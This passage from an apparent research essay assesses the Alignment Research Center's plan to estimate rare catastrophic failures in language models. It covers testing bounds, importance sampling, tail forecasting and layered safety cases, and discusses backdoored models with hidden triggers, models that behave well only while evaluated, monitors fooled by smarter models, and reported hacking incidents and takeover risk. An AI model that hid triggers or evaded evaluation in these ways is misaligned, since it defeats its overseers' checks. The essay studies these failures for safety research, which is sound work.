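Without such methods, a developer falls back on counting failures. If a model fails with probability p on each of N independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. This is 5% when p is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a million clean tests give the earlier bound of about three in a million. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound still allows 3,000 failures a day. To lower that to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

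The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 templates and makes 1,000 variants of each, and the variants of a template tend to pass or fail together. The million tests then carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so the upper bound rises to 0.3%, or three million failures a day.

Even three billion independent trials would bound the failure rate only for the distribution they came from. If a fraction f of real uses involves situations that the tests leave out, the failure rate in deployment could be as high as

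(1 − f) × 3/N + f.

With a million clean trials and f equal to one in a thousand, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which allows a million failures a day at a billion uses a day. Further testing on the old distribution would barely lower it. In Hilton's example, f rises to 1 in the year 2032, so the bound allows the model to fail every time.

The same point applies to a developer's credences. Suppose the developer starts with a 1% credence that the model fails openly on one input in 100,000, and a 1% credence that it has a trigger outside the test distribution. If the model then passes a million tests, the first credence drops to about one in two million, because an openly failing model would pass them all only about once in 22,000 attempts. The second stays at about 1%, because a model with a hidden trigger passes the tests as reliably as a harmless one.

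### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi thinks mechanistic estimates are unlikely to work anyway. If he is right, we would lose less by giving them up. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to ARC's plan.

His first objection is that some of the relevant facts are not in the model. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 sampled prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10^-12. But untrue prompts may well be unkind more often than other prompts are. If one in a thousand of the extremely untrue prompts has the other two properties, the true probability is 2 × 10^-7, which is 25,000 times higher.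 This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the weights could miss it.

ARC answered that an estimator needs to know only as much as the model does. If the model's weights encode the correlation, the explanation should include it, and otherwise the model cannot exploit it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a scheming model but thinks it makes the method much less useful for ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably does not know how often users will provoke it. He also says that after a year of trying, he still could not explain what ARC meant by a model "knowing" something.

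ARC now allows an explanation to take facts about the outside world as given. Christiano said in 2026 that ARC would aim to learn roughly the facts that the model could have learned by reducing its training loss. This clarifies "as much as the model knows", but ARC could still miss correlations that never affected the training loss, so Matolcsi's point about ordinary misbehaviour seems to stand. Christiano says this part of the plan has received less attention than the rest.

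Another objection is that dangerous distributions would be hard to find. If nobody can produce a convincing newspaper from 2032, ARC would like an attacker to produce a distribution that contains one somewhere. Matolcsi thinks it would be very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample looks realistic, and even harder to guess which distribution would cause trouble without being able to identify a single bad input.

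Hilton proposes randomising whatever the attacker can't fill in convincingly, such as the name of the president. Suppose three neurons each check one detail of the article, and a random choice satisfies each check one time in a thousand. All three checks then succeed about once in a billion articles. If an estimator detects from the network's structure that the three neurons together would cause a catastrophe, it can flag the danger without knowing what activates any of them. This makes the attacker's task easier, but the attacker still has to suspect that dates matter.

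Matolcsi's main worry is that such estimates may be impossible for a capable model. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular death threat. A story can reach that ending in so many ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add them up. If the model can search the web, that chance also depends on what is on the internet.

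ARC would reply again that it needs to know only as much as the model does. A scheming model presumably has some estimate of how likely its trigger is, and a developer would very much like to know it. But Matolcsi argues that extracting this estimate is the same problem as extracting any other hidden belief, which ARC was already trying to solve. The model would arrive at the estimate in one piece of strategic planning, so he sees no reason why tracking probabilities through the network over many inputs would help to find it.

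These objections apply whether or not short explanations exist. They make it less likely that the conjecture would lead to a guarantee even if it were true, so we lose less if it is false.

### Estimating rare outputs without a full explanation

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the comparison of rare-output estimators mentioned earlier in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformer language models with one, two and four layers, which Hilton describes as having roughly a million parameters. They drew inputs from eight distributions, each of which chose the token (a word or part of a word) at every position independently. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they picked a random token, such as "tree", and estimated how often the model would rank it first as the next token.

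The researchers chose tokens whose true probabilities lay between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples. They ran the model about a billion times to learn the true probabilities.

The most successful methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, each sample that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose the model outputs "tree" only when one particular token comes first and another comes second, and each has a probability of one in 10,000, so the true probability of "tree" is 10^-8. If q raises both to one in ten, one sample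 in a hundred produces "tree", and each counts as (1/1,000)², or 10^-6. The average over all samples is 0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8, which matches the true probability. With 100,000 samples there would be about a thousand hits, enough to estimate the probability to within a few percent.

The difficulty is choosing q. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One version raised the probability of each helpful token separately. The other started with a random input and repeatedly replaced tokens, favouring replacements that seemed likely to move the model closer to producing the rare output. It could therefore also find tokens that matter only in combination.

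Activation extrapolation, the approach closer to ARC's own ideas, models the network's internal activity instead of searching for inputs. The best version, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits the activity in the final hidden layer into two parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b and calculates how often the combinations would produce the target token. It gets ten billion combinations from 100,000 runs, and a sorting trick keeps the computation close to that of the original runs.

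For example, suppose "tree" requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one run in 10,000. In 100,000 runs, the researchers would see about ten of each and probably never both in the same run. Pairing every a with every b gives about 100 successes among ten billion combinations, an estimate of 10^-8. This method applies the presumption of independence to two halves of a layer, and the estimate is wrong if the halves are related.

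Quadratic logit decomposition came second to importance sampling, ahead of a simpler method that fitted a Gaussian to the activity. It also beat ordinary sampling, which gets almost no hits and so amounts to guessing the same constant for every token. Results varied a lot between input distributions. Matolcsi calls the work a cool paper but a negative result for ARC's methods. This is early evidence, because activation extrapolation used only the last layer. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of earlier layers.

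None of these methods would find a well-hidden trigger. Gradients don't lead towards the factors of RSA-2048, so importance sampling would find no hits and return an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition only combines activity that has already occurred in its samples, so it will miss the part of the network that responds to the trigger if that part has never been active. Learning a network's features from ordinary data has a similar problem. As the Alignment Research Center notes, a feature representing lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for describing typical behaviour, so a method designed to describe typical behaviour is unlikely to learn it.

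After these experiments, ARC turned to networks with random weights and the matching sampling principle. Other researchers have since applied importance sampling to harmful behaviour in language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a given query produces a harmful response. This chance can be small but not zero because a model's responses to the same query vary. They steer the model towards harmful behaviour, sample responses from the steered model, and correct for the steering. They also describe concurrent work by Dorman and colleagues, who use a different sampling method to find rare outputs and test it on the readability of simple stories.

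A developer could use such estimates to find queries on which a model's refusals occasionally fail, but the estimates would not reveal a model whose harmful behavior is triggered by the year 2032. For a query without the trigger, the probability of harm is close to zero, so even a perfect estimate of it would give no warning.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

A developer can also extrapolate from test queries to the much larger number of queries in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produced the behaviour in testing can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test set.

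Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by a constant factor. This follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations, if the distribution has a Gumbel tail, which is a common form. They estimate the factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

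Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1% have at least 10^-4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it falls to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 10^-1.78, or one success in 60 attempts, even though only about one query in a test set of 1,000 would succeed more than once in 10,000 attempts.

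Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote the requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

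The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the forecasts must have been far off. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer could still use the method to decide where to look for problems, but would be unwise to treat a single forecast as a bound.

A hidden trigger breaks the assumption that the tail continues smoothly beyond the test data. Suppose one query in ten million contains the trigger, and the model always complies with it. A set of 1,000 test queries has a 99.99% chance of containing none. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then reflect only ordinary refusal failures. The forecast follows their trend, but the true Q(n) jumps to 1 at ten million queries. If the trigger never appears in the test distribution, it also breaks the more basic assumption that test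 and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

### Whether weaker evidence is enough

A safety case is a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. In 2026 no such argument can rest on a full mechanistic explanation of a frontier model, because ARC cannot yet explain even its 432-parameter network to its own satisfaction. If the conjecture turned out to be false, developers would therefore keep all the evidence they now have, but they would have less hope of replacing it with something better.

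Christiano sorts most current alignment research into work on how models generalise from training, on stopping malicious behaviour, and on detecting misalignment. A safety case can draw on all three, but a deliberately hidden failure threatens each one. Changes to the training process may not help if capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards. Monitors may stop working when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Evaluations can reveal misalignment that the developer has no good way to remove, and a model that knows it is being evaluated can behave well until the evaluation ends.

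Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. The other 70–80% is perhaps the best support for the view that layered, weaker evidence is enough, and that developers don't need a bound on every possible failure if they have several imperfect defences and keep improving them. Christiano thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, and that today's systems would still have to get past a few lines of defence before they posed a significant risk of takeover.

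The case for layers depends on how often they fail together. Suppose training, monitoring and evaluation each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their misses are independent, one in a thousand gets past all three. But if one dangerous model in a hundred hides its intentions well enough to defeat every layer, about 1.1% get past all three, about eleven times as many. A layered safety case thus relies on a presumption of independence, much as a mechanistic estimator does, and deceptive models are a likely reason for it to fail. Christiano similarly says that the breakdown of different monitoring and control methods seems highly correlated.

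The case for layered safeguards is strongest for failures that developers can survive and learn from. A model that occasionally gives out dangerous instructions will usually do so where a monitor or a user can see it, and the developer can then fix the problem. A successful takeover would leave no chance to fix anything. A monitor may also be weaker than the model it watches. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a smarter model could learn to fool the center's proposed catastrophe detector.

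One participant in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* was much more pessimistic than Christiano. They argued that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on vaguely well-behaved examples, and that no current technique has a real chance of scaling much further. They pointed to recent incidents in which models hacked external companies and developers took weeks to notice. In their view, such incidents had occurred at similar rates across developers that had invested very differently in alignment. If this is accurate, the layers are weak even against behaviour that wasn't carefully hidden. Christiano replied that he was more optimistic that changes to training would help, but he did not pursue the argument.

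Christiano supports ARC's work because he thinks developers need a backup plan. If existing methods break down, he expects the world could delay uncontrollable AI by months or years rather than decades. People would spend much of that time on immediate threats, and AI systems might still be poor at the conceptual work a new approach needs. He therefore wants researchers to do some of that work in advance, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He doesn't think waiting to see how current methods fail would help much, because he sees no conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) to earn a reward and one that tries to take over a government.

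He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. The benefit is modest, but he thinks few other projects offer as much. The estimate depends on his two bets about explanations, so a relevant refutation of the conjecture would make the backup less promising without making existing methods more likely to work.

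Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan almost no chance but thinks parts of it could be useful. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools could improve adversarial training by letting developers train against distributions instead of individual inputs. He also hopes anomaly detection will yield techniques that are valuable "as a part of a larger portfolio of safety methods". Such techniques would add another layer of evidence without requiring every network to have an explanation.

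Christiano accepts that there is a good argument for working on the existing layers instead. He thinks it is fairly likely that current methods could in principle scale to superhuman AI, but that a takeover happens anyway because developers implement them badly.
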